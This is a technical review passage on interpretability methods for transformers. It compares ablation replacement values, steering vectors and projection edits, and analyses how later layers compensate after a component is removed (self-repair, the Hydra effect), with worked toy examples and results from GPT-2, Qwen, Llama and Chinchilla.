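Editing the writers and editing the stream have different effects in later layers. Suppose a later component writes (1, 0), which has a coordinate of 0.8 along d. If the researcher projected d out of the stream only once, this write changes z from 0 to 0.8. If she instead projected d out of every matrix that writes to the stream, no component can write along d. In rotated coordinates, she has performed do(z = 0) at every layer and every position by changing every writer's mechanism.

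Khemais stresses that deleting terms from a sum differs from projecting the sum, because projection also removes the surviving terms' components in the removed direction. This explains the difference between z = 2 and z = 0.

Deleting a term can also lead to a different conclusion than replacing it with its value on another prompt. Suppose the sign of a score determines the model's answer, the score starts at −3, and two heads each add 4 on prompt P and 1 on prompt Q. The score is then 5 on P and −1 on Q. Copying either head's 4 into the run on Q raises that score to 2 and flips the answer. Deleting either head's term lowers the score to 1 on P and −2 on Q, so neither answer changes. Both effects follow from the same subtraction as direct logit attribution, and Khemais proves that neither effect bounds the other.

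Khemais treats deleting the head's own term as exact and assuming that everything else stays the same as an approximation. In small transformers trained on a synthetic task, the simplified model predicted the edited network less well the more removing the head changed the MLP in the same layer, with a rank correlation of −0.83 over 39 sets of ablations. A threshold that seemed to separate good predictions from bad in the first 14 sets failed to do so in the other 25.

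### Adding a vector

Steering adds the same vector c · d on every prompt, which changes the coordinate along d from z to z + c. With c = −4.8, the first input in the example goes from z = 4.8 to 0, and the neurons end at (−0.84, 1.12), as they do after projection. On the second input, z goes from 4 to −0.8, so the two inputs still differ by 0.8 along d. The edit shifts z, but z still depends on the input, so the arrows into z remain in the causal graph. By Woodward's first condition, this is not an intervention on z, because the input still helps determine its value.

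Rotating the coordinates doesn't help either. In every intervention algebra, performing a hard intervention twice has the same effect as performing it once, whereas adding c twice adds 2c. So no new set of variables can turn "add c to z" into a hard intervention on one of them. A researcher can describe steering as a hard intervention only by enlarging the graph with a variable s that is normally 0 and is added to the stream. Steering is then do(s = c · d), which is accurate but mostly describes s.

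Because z still depends on the input and later components are nonlinear, the same shift can have very different effects on different prompts. If a component responds only to the part of z above 3, lowering z by 1 changes its response on a prompt with z = 4.8 but not on one with z = 2.5. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reviews evidence that steering often works on average but fails, or has the opposite of the intended effect, on individual prompts. In tests on 36 datasets of assistant behaviour and personality, steering was more reliable when the differences between activations for opposite answers pointed in similar directions, and when the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector. Braun concludes that a fixed linear shift is too crude for behaviours that the model does not represent linearly.

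Steering can also act through a part of the stream that never varies. Geiger and colleagues point out that a vector may have the same value on every input, so swapping in its value from another prompt changes nothing, but adding to it changes the output. They conclude that steering results can show how to control a network without showing how it reasons.

### Steering and removing the same direction

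Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, did both to the direction that separates two languages in the residual stream of Qwen 3.5-2B (24 layers) and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct (16 layers). For each layer, Srivastav computed the principal components (the directions of greatest variation) of activations on 20,000 sentence pairs and kept the component that best separated the two languages. Steering added α times the average distance between the languages along that axis, so α = 1 would move an average English state to the average Chinese position.

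Without steering, Qwen wrote no Chinese on English prompts. When the language axis was added at layer 17 with α = 3, 95% of the characters were Chinese and the text was not unduly repetitive. As a control, Srivastav added vectors of the same length in random directions. At layer 18 with α = 5, 99.4% of the characters were Chinese with the language axis and 2.7% with the random vectors. In the other direction, on Chinese prompts, 0.1% were Chinese with the language axis and 86.6% with the random vectors.

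The removal had far less effect. Projecting out the axis in Qwen's early and middle layers left the share of Chinese at its ordinary 89%. The share fell only when the axis was projected out at the last layer, to 17.6%. In Llama, doing this at the last layer reduced the share from 93.4% to 26%. Srivastav infers that English is the models' default and that a late signal is needed to suppress it. Removal in earlier layers may have failed because later components rewrite the coordinate, or because the models also encode language in other directions. Srivastav favours the second explanation. Projecting the axis out at every layer at once would help distinguish the two.

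The inference about a default also depends on the value the edit inserted. Srivastav's formula subtracts the average activation before projecting, so the edit sets the coordinate along the axis to the average's value instead of 0. This is still a hard intervention on that coordinate. But if the average gives equal weight to both languages, as the sentence pairs suggest, the edit places every state halfway between English and Chinese. The result would then show that the final conversion maps the halfway point to English, which is a weaker claim than that English appears once the language signal is gone. Steering at the last layer also tended to send both models into repetitive loops, so that layer is not the best place to look for a default.

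### Testing whether an edit sets a state

A successful shift does not show whether later layers compute from the new value or are merely biased towards the wanted answer. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, built a task where these two possibilities predict different outputs. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. The state includes a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. At the token where the model has written the current state, they shifted the residual stream at layer 12 by the average difference between activations for the two values of the bit, within a 16-dimensional subspace, and left the written token unchanged. If the model computes from the edited bit, its next state should be the one the next move produces from the flipped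 value.

On items where the original and flipped bits lead to different next states, the model followed the flipped bit 80% of the time under one set of rules and 91% under another. With edits of the same dimension in random directions or outside the subspace, it did so about 2% of the time. When the researchers changed the next move and kept the edit, the answer changed to match. They also pasted in the state from a different run whose continuation conflicted with the current move. Under the first set of rules, the model followed the current move on 80% of items and the pasted continuation on 20%. These results are strong evidence that the edit set a variable the model uses. The edit negates the bit, as in Geiger and colleagues' example, so it sets the bit to different constants on different prompts.

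Ordinary steering did not pass a comparable test. Shih and colleagues took function vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task, and added them to prompts whose examples had scrambled answers. The tasks were turning present-tense verbs into the past tense, in a Qwen model, and translating English into Spanish, in a Llama model. For a reference, they replaced the last token's state with its state on the correctly paired prompt, at the chosen layer and every later one, which produced the right answer on all 64 test prompts. They then measured how much of the reference's gain in the right answer's log-probability margin over an alternative each edit achieved:

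| Edit at the chosen layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| State from the correct prompt, at that layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Function vector at its usual strength | 54.4% | 82.4% |
| Function vector at the size of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |

At its usual strength, the vector was 77 times as long as the typical difference between the scrambled and correct prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. So it didn't restore a state the model would have reached by itself at that point.

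In Llama, none of the vectors tested with the same length but a different direction came close to the function vector. In Qwen, three such vectors, built from other tasks or prompts, did slightly better than the right one, scoring between 61% and 67%, while a random vector scored 17.5%. A researcher who had tested only the right vector in Qwen would have wrongly concluded that the effect was specific to its direction.

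Shih and colleagues chose settings where steering worked well, and they restored the natural state at one token and one layer. Their test would have missed a task state that was spread over several positions or formed later in the computation.

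## Which value stands for a component's absence

When Srivastav removed the language axis, the edit set that coordinate to an average, and another value might have led to a different conclusion about the models' default language. Anyone who removes a whole component also has to choose a value, and the do-operator can be used with any number. In the small network at x = 2, do(A = a) gives Y = 1 + 0.5a, which is 1 for a = 0, 4 for a = 6 and 0 for a = −2. "The network without A" doesn't specify which number to use. Neither does "the network with A's information cut off", because whatever receives A's output still needs an input value. Two researchers can therefore agree that ablation is an intervention and still report different effects for the same component because they chose different values.

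### The common replacement rules

Suppose a task consists of four equally likely inputs, x = 0, 1, 2 and 5, for which A is 0, 3, 6 and 15. Six rules are in common use, and on the prompt x = 2 they give:

| Rule | What replaces A's output | Value at x = 2 | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | its average over a set of prompts | 6 | 4 |
| Noise | its ordinary output plus a random number e | 6 + e | 4 + 0.5e |
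| Resample | its output on a randomly drawn donor prompt | 3, if the donor is x = 1 | 2.5 |
| Counterfactual | its output on a matched partner prompt | −6, if the partner of x is −x | −2 |
| Optimal | the constant that gives the smallest average loss on the task | 6, for squared error | 4 |

Counterfactual ablation needs a partner prompt that differs from the original only in what the task depends on. For "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18", researchers change 1812 to 1801, so that every two-digit ending is equally valid. A second version of noise ablation replaces the component's output with a random value drawn from a distribution with the same average and spread. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses this version alongside zero, mean and resample ablation.

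Mean ablation changes nothing at x = 2, because A's value there equals the average, but it changes Y on the other three inputs. Its results therefore describe a set of prompts and depend on which prompts went into the average. Mean ablation is otherwise an ordinary hard intervention, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) writes it as one, with the average inside the do-operator.

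### Zero depends on how the network is written

Moving a constant from a component into the stream changes the effect of zeroing the component, as in the example that subtracted 6 from A. If the constant is 5 instead, so that A′ = A − 5, zeroing A′ at x = 2 gives Y = 3.5, whereas zeroing A gave Y = 1.

Resampling doesn't have this problem. With x = 1 as the donor, A is 3 and A′ is −2. The stream is 2 + 3 = 5 in the first version and 2 − 2 + 5 = 5 in the second, so Y is 2.5 in both. Mean ablation and optimal ablation also give the same result in both versions, because the average and the best constant both shift by 5 along with the component's output.

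Real transformers contain constants of this kind. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, which introduced optimal ablation, Maximilian Li and Lucas Janson write an attention head's output as an internal vector times an output matrix, plus a fixed bias vector. Zeroing the internal vector leaves the bias in the stream, whereas zeroing the output removes it. Li and Janson edit the internal vector and write that this choice doesn't affect the results for the other ablation methods. By their formula, that holds exactly for mean and resample ablation, but for zero ablation only if the bias is zero.

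Mean ablation has a weaker version of the same problem, since its result can depend on whether the input or the output is averaged. Suppose a neuron's input is −4 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half, and the neuron outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Replacing the input with its mean of −1 makes the output 0, while replacing the output with its mean makes it 1. Resampling either the input or the output gives an output of 0 or 2 with equal probability.

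### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson ask what the best performance is that the model could have achieved on the task without the component. To answer this, the replacement must not carry any information about the prompt. They call an ablation total if the replacement is statistically independent of the input, and partial if it isn't. Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation are total. Adding noise is partial because the result still contains the original value, and counterfactual ablation is partial because the partner prompt depends on the original prompt.

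In one of Li and Janson's experiments, GPT-2 XL completed factual prompts about subjects such as the Eiffel Tower and gave the right answer an average probability of 30.6%. The probability fell to 12.3% when they added noise to the words that named the subject, and to 8.7% when they replaced those words with fitted constants. This suggests that some information about the subject got through the noise.

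Total ablation can also fail when prompts differ in length. At the last position of the longest prompt, the average over prompts is just that prompt's own value, so ablation changes nothing there. Li and Janson therefore pool all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

Ablating a component by replacing its value can do damage in two ways. In deletion, the network loses information it would have used. In spoofing, the replacement inserts information. This can make the network process the prompt as if it were a different prompt, or process it unlike any training example because the new value contradicts what other components carry.

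Li and Janson illustrate the first kind of spoofing with a classifier that has two inputs and two labels and depends entirely on one component. It outputs the probabilities (1, 0) on the first input and (0, 1) on the second. If it lost the component's information and responded sensibly, it would output (0.5, 0.5). They measure the loss by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full model's probabilities and the ablated model's, which in this case would be log 2, or about 0.69. But when resampling draws the other input as the donor, it inserts the component's value from that input, so the classifier gives probability 1 to the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

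Ablation can make a network fail even when it removes no information the network was using. Suppose a component outputs 4 on half the prompts and −4 on the other half, and the only later component that uses this output squares it. The square is always 16, so resampling, which replaces the output with its value from another prompt, has no effect. Zero and mean ablation both insert 0, a value the later component never receives in ordinary runs. The square becomes 0, and the network may fail badly.

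### Why the best constant gives the smallest gap

Optimal ablation replaces a component's output A with the constant a* that minimizes g(a), the average loss over the task when every prompt receives A = a. Li and Janson prove that no total ablation gives a lower average loss.

1. A total ablation draws its replacement without regard to the prompt. So among the runs in which it draws a particular value a, the prompts have their usual distribution, and the average loss is g(a).
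2. Its overall loss is therefore an average of g(a) over the values it draws.
3. No g(a) is below g(a*), so the average can't be below g(a*) either.

The loss compares the ablated model with the full model and is 0 without ablation, so it equals the performance gap between them. In a partial ablation, the replacement depends on the prompt. The prompts that receive a given value therefore aren't a representative sample, and the gap can be smaller than with the best constant.

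On the small network, we can compute the gap for each total method. Let the loss be the squared difference between the ablated Y and the ordinary Y, which is 0.25(a − 3x)² on input x. Averaged over the four inputs:

| Replacement | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Best constant (6) | 7.875 |
| Zero, with A′ as the component | 8.125 |
| Resample | 15.75 |
| Zero, with A as the component | 16.875 |

Zeroing A′ is nearly optimal only because 5 happens to be close to 6. The best constant here is also the mean, and Li and Janson show that this is always true if the loss is squared error and the output depends linearly on the component. Neither condition holds in a real network, so they start from the mean and adjust the constant by gradient descent.

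All total ablations remove the same information, so Li and Janson conclude that any loss beyond the optimal gap comes from spoofing. They accept that the optimal gap may still include some spoofing, because every possible replacement value may convey at least weak information to the rest of the network.

### The comparison on GPT-2

They tested this on Wang and colleagues' name task in GPT-2 small. They ablated each attention head and MLP layer separately and compared every method with counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with the output it produces when the names in the prompt are changed.

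| Rule | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this rule's gap, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

On their reasoning, spoofing accounts for about 89% of the median component's zero-ablation gap and 67% of its mean-ablation gap. A researcher who treats the whole gap as lost information would therefore overstate that loss by a factor of about nine with zero ablation and three with mean ablation.

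Optimal ablation agrees with counterfactual ablation less closely than the rank correlation suggests. The two gaps are almost the same size for the median component, but the average counterfactual gap is more than eight times the average optimal gap, so the disagreement must be concentrated in the components with the largest effects. One plausible reason is that some of these components are heads that copy names into the output, and a counterfactual run makes them copy the wrong name, which is spoofing of the first kind. Because of this spoofing, counterfactual ablation isn't a neutral standard for judging the other methods, although Li and Janson consider it the best of the earlier methods when suitable pairs of inputs can be constructed.

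### The case for each value

Zero ablation needs no reference data and removes everything the component writes. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that appear when developers train models to reason, splits a head's output into its average over a reference set and the deviation from that average. Zeroing removes both parts, while mean ablation keeps the average. The paper uses zero ablation partly because the versions of mean ablation it tested often distinguished only weakly between groups of heads. It treats a large effect as evidence only that the model needs the head under complete removal. However, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component.

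Training can make zero a neutral value. Dropout, for example, randomly sets values to zero during training, so later components learn to work when a value is missing. Li and Janson argue that this would make zero ablation accurate but less useful, because such training also rewards redundancy, and a network is harder to interpret when many components can do the same job.

Mean ablation keeps whatever the component contributes on every prompt and removes only the variation. The weakness is that the average may be a value the component never takes. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, show a neuron in the language model RoBERTa whose values cluster around two peaks, neither of them at zero. They propose using the most common value instead, which they call peak ablation. They disabled randomly chosen attention neurons in four models and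 measured how often each model still gave the right answer. With half the neurons disabled:

| Rule | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 55.1% | 60.1% |
| Peak | 44.5% | 51.3% |
| Mean | 42.4% | 49.7% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% |
| Resample, three kinds of random text | 26.0–29.9% | 17.9–27.0% |

Zero did nearly as well as the other constants, which makes sense because most of the neurons tested have values centred on zero. In an image model, the three constants did not differ significantly. With 90% of neurons disabled in RoBERTa, peak ablation did worse than zero ablation. Resampling did poorly partly because the replacement activations came from random characters, random tokens or text that OPT had generated, not from prompts for a matching task.

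The advantage of resampling is that it inserts only values the component really produces. But each of those values belongs to some other prompt. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, show how much this matters by placing several kinds of ablation on one scale. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. If such a neuron has the value a on the prompt and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m, a replacement value v has the dose:

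dose = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

The neuron's ordinary value has a dose of +1, the partner's value −1, and the midpoint 0. Suppose the neuron is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, so the midpoint m is 4. Zeroing it on the true statement gives a dose of 2 × 4 / (−2) = −4, which is four times as far from the midpoint as the false statement's own value, in the same direction. Zeroing it on the false statement gives +4, which is also in the false direction. The neuron now has the same value on both prompts, but that value makes both look more false than the false statement ordinarily does.

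Mean ablation has an average dose of about 0 if the reference set contains as many true statements as false ones, but the dose for a single pair can be far from 0. If the average is 4 and the neuron is 4.6 on one statement and 4.4 on its partner, the dose on the first is 2 × 0.5 / (−0.2) = −5. The largest dose that Ahmad and colleagues found for mean ablation was 5.1 in absolute value. Resampling from a balanced set also gives an average dose of 0, but no individual run has that dose. About half the time the donor is of the same kind and changes almost nothing, and otherwise it swaps the verdict signal.

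Another option is to replace the component's output with the midpoint between its outputs on two matched inputs, which requires a variable with two settings. When that variable is whether a statement is true, the replacement removes only that information. This is a partial ablation in Li and Janson's sense, because the midpoint differs between pairs.

### Does a fitted value do work of its own?

The smallest gap is the right measure if the question is how much the network depends on information from the component. A critic can reply that a value chosen to minimise loss may reproduce part of the component's effect. Suppose a head writes 5 in favour of "is" after singular subjects and −5 after plural ones, and every sentence in the task has a singular subject. The best constant is 5, and the gap is 0. This correctly measures the network's dependence on information from the head, because the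 head's output is the same for every prompt. But the head still contributes to the answer "is", as zero ablation would show. Mean ablation would also miss this contribution, because the average is 5 too.

The target used to fit the constant also matters. Li and Janson compare the ablated model with the full model, so the ablated model can't score better than the original. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, fits the constant to the correct answers instead. Li and Janson note that against such a target, a reduced network can do better than the full one on a narrow task, because the full model may trade performance on that task for performance elsewhere. A constant fitted this way could correct the model's mistakes, and the performance gap between the full and ablated models would then understate the component's role.

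The concern grows when a researcher removes many components at once and fits their constants together. In GPT-2 small, one constant for every component and the input would come to about 19,000 numbers. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) jointly fitted constants for everything outside a chosen set of components, then checked whether the remaining network made the same mistakes as the full model. Fitting improved the agreement for some sets on a code-documentation task, but large disagreements remained on the name task. So a small loss doesn't show that the remaining components work as the full model does.

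Li and Janson's best defence is that the fitted constants are the same for every prompt, so they can't supply information about a particular one. The constants could still encode what all the prompts in a task have in common.

### Activations outside the usual range

Almost any ablation puts the network in a state it wouldn't reach by itself. Li and Janson observe that a neuron's value can usually be recovered almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so changing it alone nearly always creates an impossible combination of values. They consider this objection too broad to be useful, because some impossible combinations make no difference to later components. It is also too narrow, because a value inserted from another prompt can give the network wrong information even when the result looks normal.

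Such a combination can matter. Suppose the small network also has a component C = max(0, x − A). On the task's four inputs, A is at least as large as x, so C is always 0. Zeroing A makes C positive on x = 1, 2 and 5. Mean ablation leaves C at 0, because 6 is larger than every x. Resampling uses only real values of A, but still makes C positive in 4 of the 16 pairs of input and donor, such as x = 5 with a donor of 1. If C affected the output, the measured effect of zeroing or resampling A would come partly from the loss of A and partly from C, which is always 0 in ordinary runs.

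Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that repeatedly swapping individual coordinates between natural states eventually produces a state outside the natural region, for almost every shape of region except a box aligned with the axes. For example, suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from the centre, even though each coordinate is within its natural range.

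They also tested three methods on trained networks: adding the average difference between two groups, replacing activations with sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and swapping learned subspaces between prompts. All three produced activations that were further from the natural distribution than natural activations were from one another. These methods mostly change a variable rather than remove it, so the results don't show how far zero or mean ablation moves a network's activations from that distribution.

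Experiments that remove most of a network give more direct evidence. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) zeroed 71% to 95% of the arrows in the unrolled graphs of several models. Models with at least 410 million parameters answered fewer than 0.4% of prompts correctly, which the paper attributes to activations outside their natural region. Replacing the same contributions with their averages left accuracy between 14% and 68%. Both edits stop the removed arrows from distinguishing one prompt's words from another's, so most of the drop in accuracy under zero ablation must come from the inserted value.

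Grant and colleagues call a departure from natural activations harmless if later computation ignores it, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive in natural runs. In their toy network, three units determine whether an input is classified as A. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B input changes the classification to A, as the researcher hoped, but in one of the two cases the only support for A comes from a unit that is inactive on every natural input. The result therefore doesn't show how the network normally reaches that classification.

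It is less clear how common this is in practice. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four pretrained language models, so they knew which successful interventions depended on those pathways. The distance between an edited activation and its nearest natural neighbours was a poor guide to which successes used the wrong mechanism. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", it identified them less well than chance in every model. A test further downstream worked better. It forces later neurons back into the range they have in natural runs with the same output and measures how much of the decision disappears. This test was reliable when the pathway pushed single neurons outside their range, but often unreliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

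In GPT-2 and Pythia models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. The share was about 30% for one deliberately restricted search method on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen studied patching, steering and learned subspaces, so the small share in GPT-2 can't be assumed to hold for zero ablation. It does suggest that replacing activations with moderate, realistic values rarely triggers this failure in older models.

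Newer methods are designed to keep edited activations closer to natural ones. When searching for a subspace, Grant and colleagues add a penalty that is smaller when the edited activation resembles an average of natural activations with the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this brought edited activations closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. They caution that greater closeness makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out. When Liu and Chen applied a penalty to later layers in GPT-2, the share of the unrestricted search's successes that relied mainly on a planted pathway fell from nearly all to under 5%. Neither penalty determines which value should represent a component's absence, because both require an intended value.

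The most practical safeguard is to repeat the removal with several values. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) did this for a set of heads that lead a model to follow examples such as 3 + 3 = 7, where every sum is one too high. With zero ablation, mean ablation and a replacement specific to each prompt, the model returned to ordinary addition on every test item, so that conclusion doesn't depend on the value. But in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), the value affected how well ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one identified GPT-2's backup heads, which take over when others fail. The ranking was a poor method overall, scoring 0.60 with zero ablation, 0.69 with resampling and 0.75 with the mean, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

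## What the rest of the network does after a removal

When a researcher inserts a value, every later component that reads it may compute a new output, but the do-operator leaves those components' mechanisms unchanged. In the small network, do(A = 0) moves B from −4 to −1 without altering B's equation. A transformer's weights also stay the same throughout the run, unlike a brain, which can form new connections after an injury.

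B's response offsets part of the removal's effect, so the total effect is −3 although the direct effect is −6. If B's response offset all of it, the removal would still be an intervention, because the definition concerns A's equation and sets no minimum effect size. Even do(A = 6) at x = 2 is a hard intervention, although it changes no values in the run.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues had already seen such offsetting, now called self-repair, in GPT-2 small. When they ablated the heads that copy the right name into the output, other heads copied it instead. McGrath and colleagues then measured the effect across all 32 layers of their Chinchilla model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and tracked the logit of the token that the model ordinarily ranks first. For each prompt and each layer, they took these steps:

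1. Run the prompt and use direct logit attribution to find how much every attention layer and MLP layer contributes to that logit.
2. Replace one layer's output at the last token with its output on another prompt, using 15 donors in turn.
3. Calculate every layer's contribution again in the ablated run.
4. Add up the changes in the later layers' contributions. The sum is the compensatory effect.

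In the small network, B's contribution rises from −4 to −1 when A is set to 0, so the compensatory effect is +3.

McGrath and colleagues had expected the total effect of an ablation to be at least as large as the direct effect, since losing a layer might also disrupt later layers that rely on it. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In their examples, one later attention layer contributed more after the ablation (layer 20 after the loss of layer 18), while the other attention layers hardly changed. They call this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. The late MLP layers ordinarily lower the top token's logit, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, but they lowered it less after the ablation.

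For each attention layer, they then fitted a line predicting the compensatory effect from the layer's direct effect. The fit was best at layer 23, where the line explained 92% of the variance. That percentage measures how closely the compensatory effect followed the line, while the slope measures how much of the loss the later layers restored. At middle layers, the two kinds of response together restored about 70% of the lost logit, and the slope was below 1 at every layer after the 13th. Later attention layers accounted for more of the response when the ablated layer was early, but when layer 23 was ablated, almost all of it came from the MLP layers.

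The relation was weak at both ends of the network. Early layers have large total effects but almost no direct effect, and the last layers have few layers after them that could respond.

Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout during training produces backup heads. The Chinchilla model self-repairs even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break a component and so favour networks that can do without it.

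### Two ways to hide a removal

McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to show how a total effect can be zero. It has an input u, a component x = u, and an output y = x + f(x, u), where f stands for everything that comes after x. They ask which functions f would leave y unchanged under do(x = 0), and give two:

- Erasure: f = −x.
- Self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise.

For u = 2, the two functions give:

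| | f, ordinary run | f under do(x = 0) | y, ordinary run | y under do(x = 0) | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Under erasure, y is 0 in every run, as in the earlier example of two cancelling paths. Under self-repair, y carries the value of u. It gets that value from x in the ordinary run and from f after the removal, so f must have its own access to u. The second function has two branches, and the removal only determines which one applies.

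Setting x to 5 instead of 0 distinguishes erasure from self-repair. Erasure still gives 5 − 5 = 0, but self-repair gives 5 + 2 = 7. Self-repair hides the removal only when x is set to 0.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies a puzzle by the philosopher Ned Hall to neural networks, and erasure also has the puzzle's structure. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of it and survives because he ducked, but he would also have survived without the boulder. In erasure, f depends on x and y depends on f, but y does not depend on x. So finding by patching that one component affects a second, and that the second affects the output, does not show that the first affects the output.

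### Normalisation and later components

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers on one kind of prompt. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in several model families, on up to a million tokens of general text. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is about 0.3.

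"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" measured the effect of removing individual attention heads, testing each on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. For many heads in later layers, the rest of the network compensated for the removal, an effect called self-repair. The compensation was usually incomplete, and it varied widely even for the same head. It could be negligible on one token and exceed the whole loss on another, so that the model did better without the head.

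Even heads in the last layer of a Pythia model showed self-repair, although no attention or MLP layer came after them. Only the final normalisation could respond. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream, so the divisor falls from S to S′ and the other contributions grow:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ablation sets that contribution to zero. If S/S′ is 1.02, the first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than a third of the loss.

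The change in the divisor also depends on the inserted value. For one head in Pythia-160M, the divisor fell on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zeroing a head that favours the correct token can even raise that token's logit.

Rushing and Nanda found that normalisation offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, after they capped each token's figure between 0% and 100%. Elsewhere in the paper they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different fraction. They treat the number as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise estimate.

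The rest of the self-repair came from later attention heads and MLP layers, for which the paper gives no comparable percentage. In the last MLP layer, a few neurons accounted for a large share of the self-repair. When one head in Llama-7B was ablated, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008, offset 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Many of these neurons ordinarily lower the correct token's logit and lower it less after the ablation, as in the toy model's erasure. Different neurons compensate on different prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for compensation on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

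Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models repair themselves deliberately, but came to suspect that much of the effect is a side effect of activations that never occur in ordinary runs. They also discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that each layer reduces the error in a running prediction of the next token. If one head fails to copy a name, a later head can respond to the error that remains. GPT-2's backup heads copy names in some ordinary text, which supports the hypothesis. Anecdotal evidence suggests that induction heads are not self-repaired, which would count against it.

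### What later measurements confirmed

Two studies from 2026 measured how the response grows with the size of the removal, which helps show whether backups switch on or are active all along. *Conditional Co-Ablation* studied the GPT-2 heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. Removing the three name-copying heads lowered the logit margin of the right name over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29. The direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose gradually from 0.57 to 1.68 as more of the three heads were removed.

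To test whether the backups caused the repair, the study removed the three heads and held the eight backups at their ordinary outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57. By this measure, the backups had made up for about two thirds of the loss, close to the 70% that McGrath and colleagues found in a different model and task.

Ahmad and colleagues went further with the dose scale on which +1 is a neuron's ordinary value, 0 the midpoint and −1 its value on the matched statement. They changed the one or two neurons that carry most of a true-or-false verdict and measured how much 81 later neurons and other directions contributed to it. Between −1 and +1, most of them followed a straight line:

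contribution = baseline + slope × dose

The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81, and it was negative for 52 of those 68. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at two other doses, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

The small network's B behaves the same way. At x = 2, B = −1 − 0.5A, so B is −4 when A is 6, −1 when A is 0 and +2 when A is −6. B opposes A throughout, and it raises Y when A is −6. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of an opposition that was present before the ablation. This is closer to the toy model's erasure than to its self-repair.

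The GPT-2 heads fit this account reasonably well. *Conditional Co-Ablation* calls them dormant, but they already contributed 0.57 before any removal, and their response was graded. Ahmad and colleagues also found straight lines with negative slopes for seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task. The other three could still have a response that starts only beyond some threshold.

The unevenness Rushing and Nanda observed is compatible with fixed slopes, because each random donor text is a different, uncontrolled dose. But the evidence for the straight lines comes mainly from one task with two possible answers. Ahmad and colleagues also chose the 81 directions because their outputs promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. The models they tested have 7 to 9 billion parameters, about the size of the Chinchilla model.

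The estimate for normalisation has held up less well. Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to normalisation. The two figures probably differ because removing a head's output usually shortens the stream, whereas swapping a neuron's value between two matched statements may not. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance when the divisors were held at their ordinary values.

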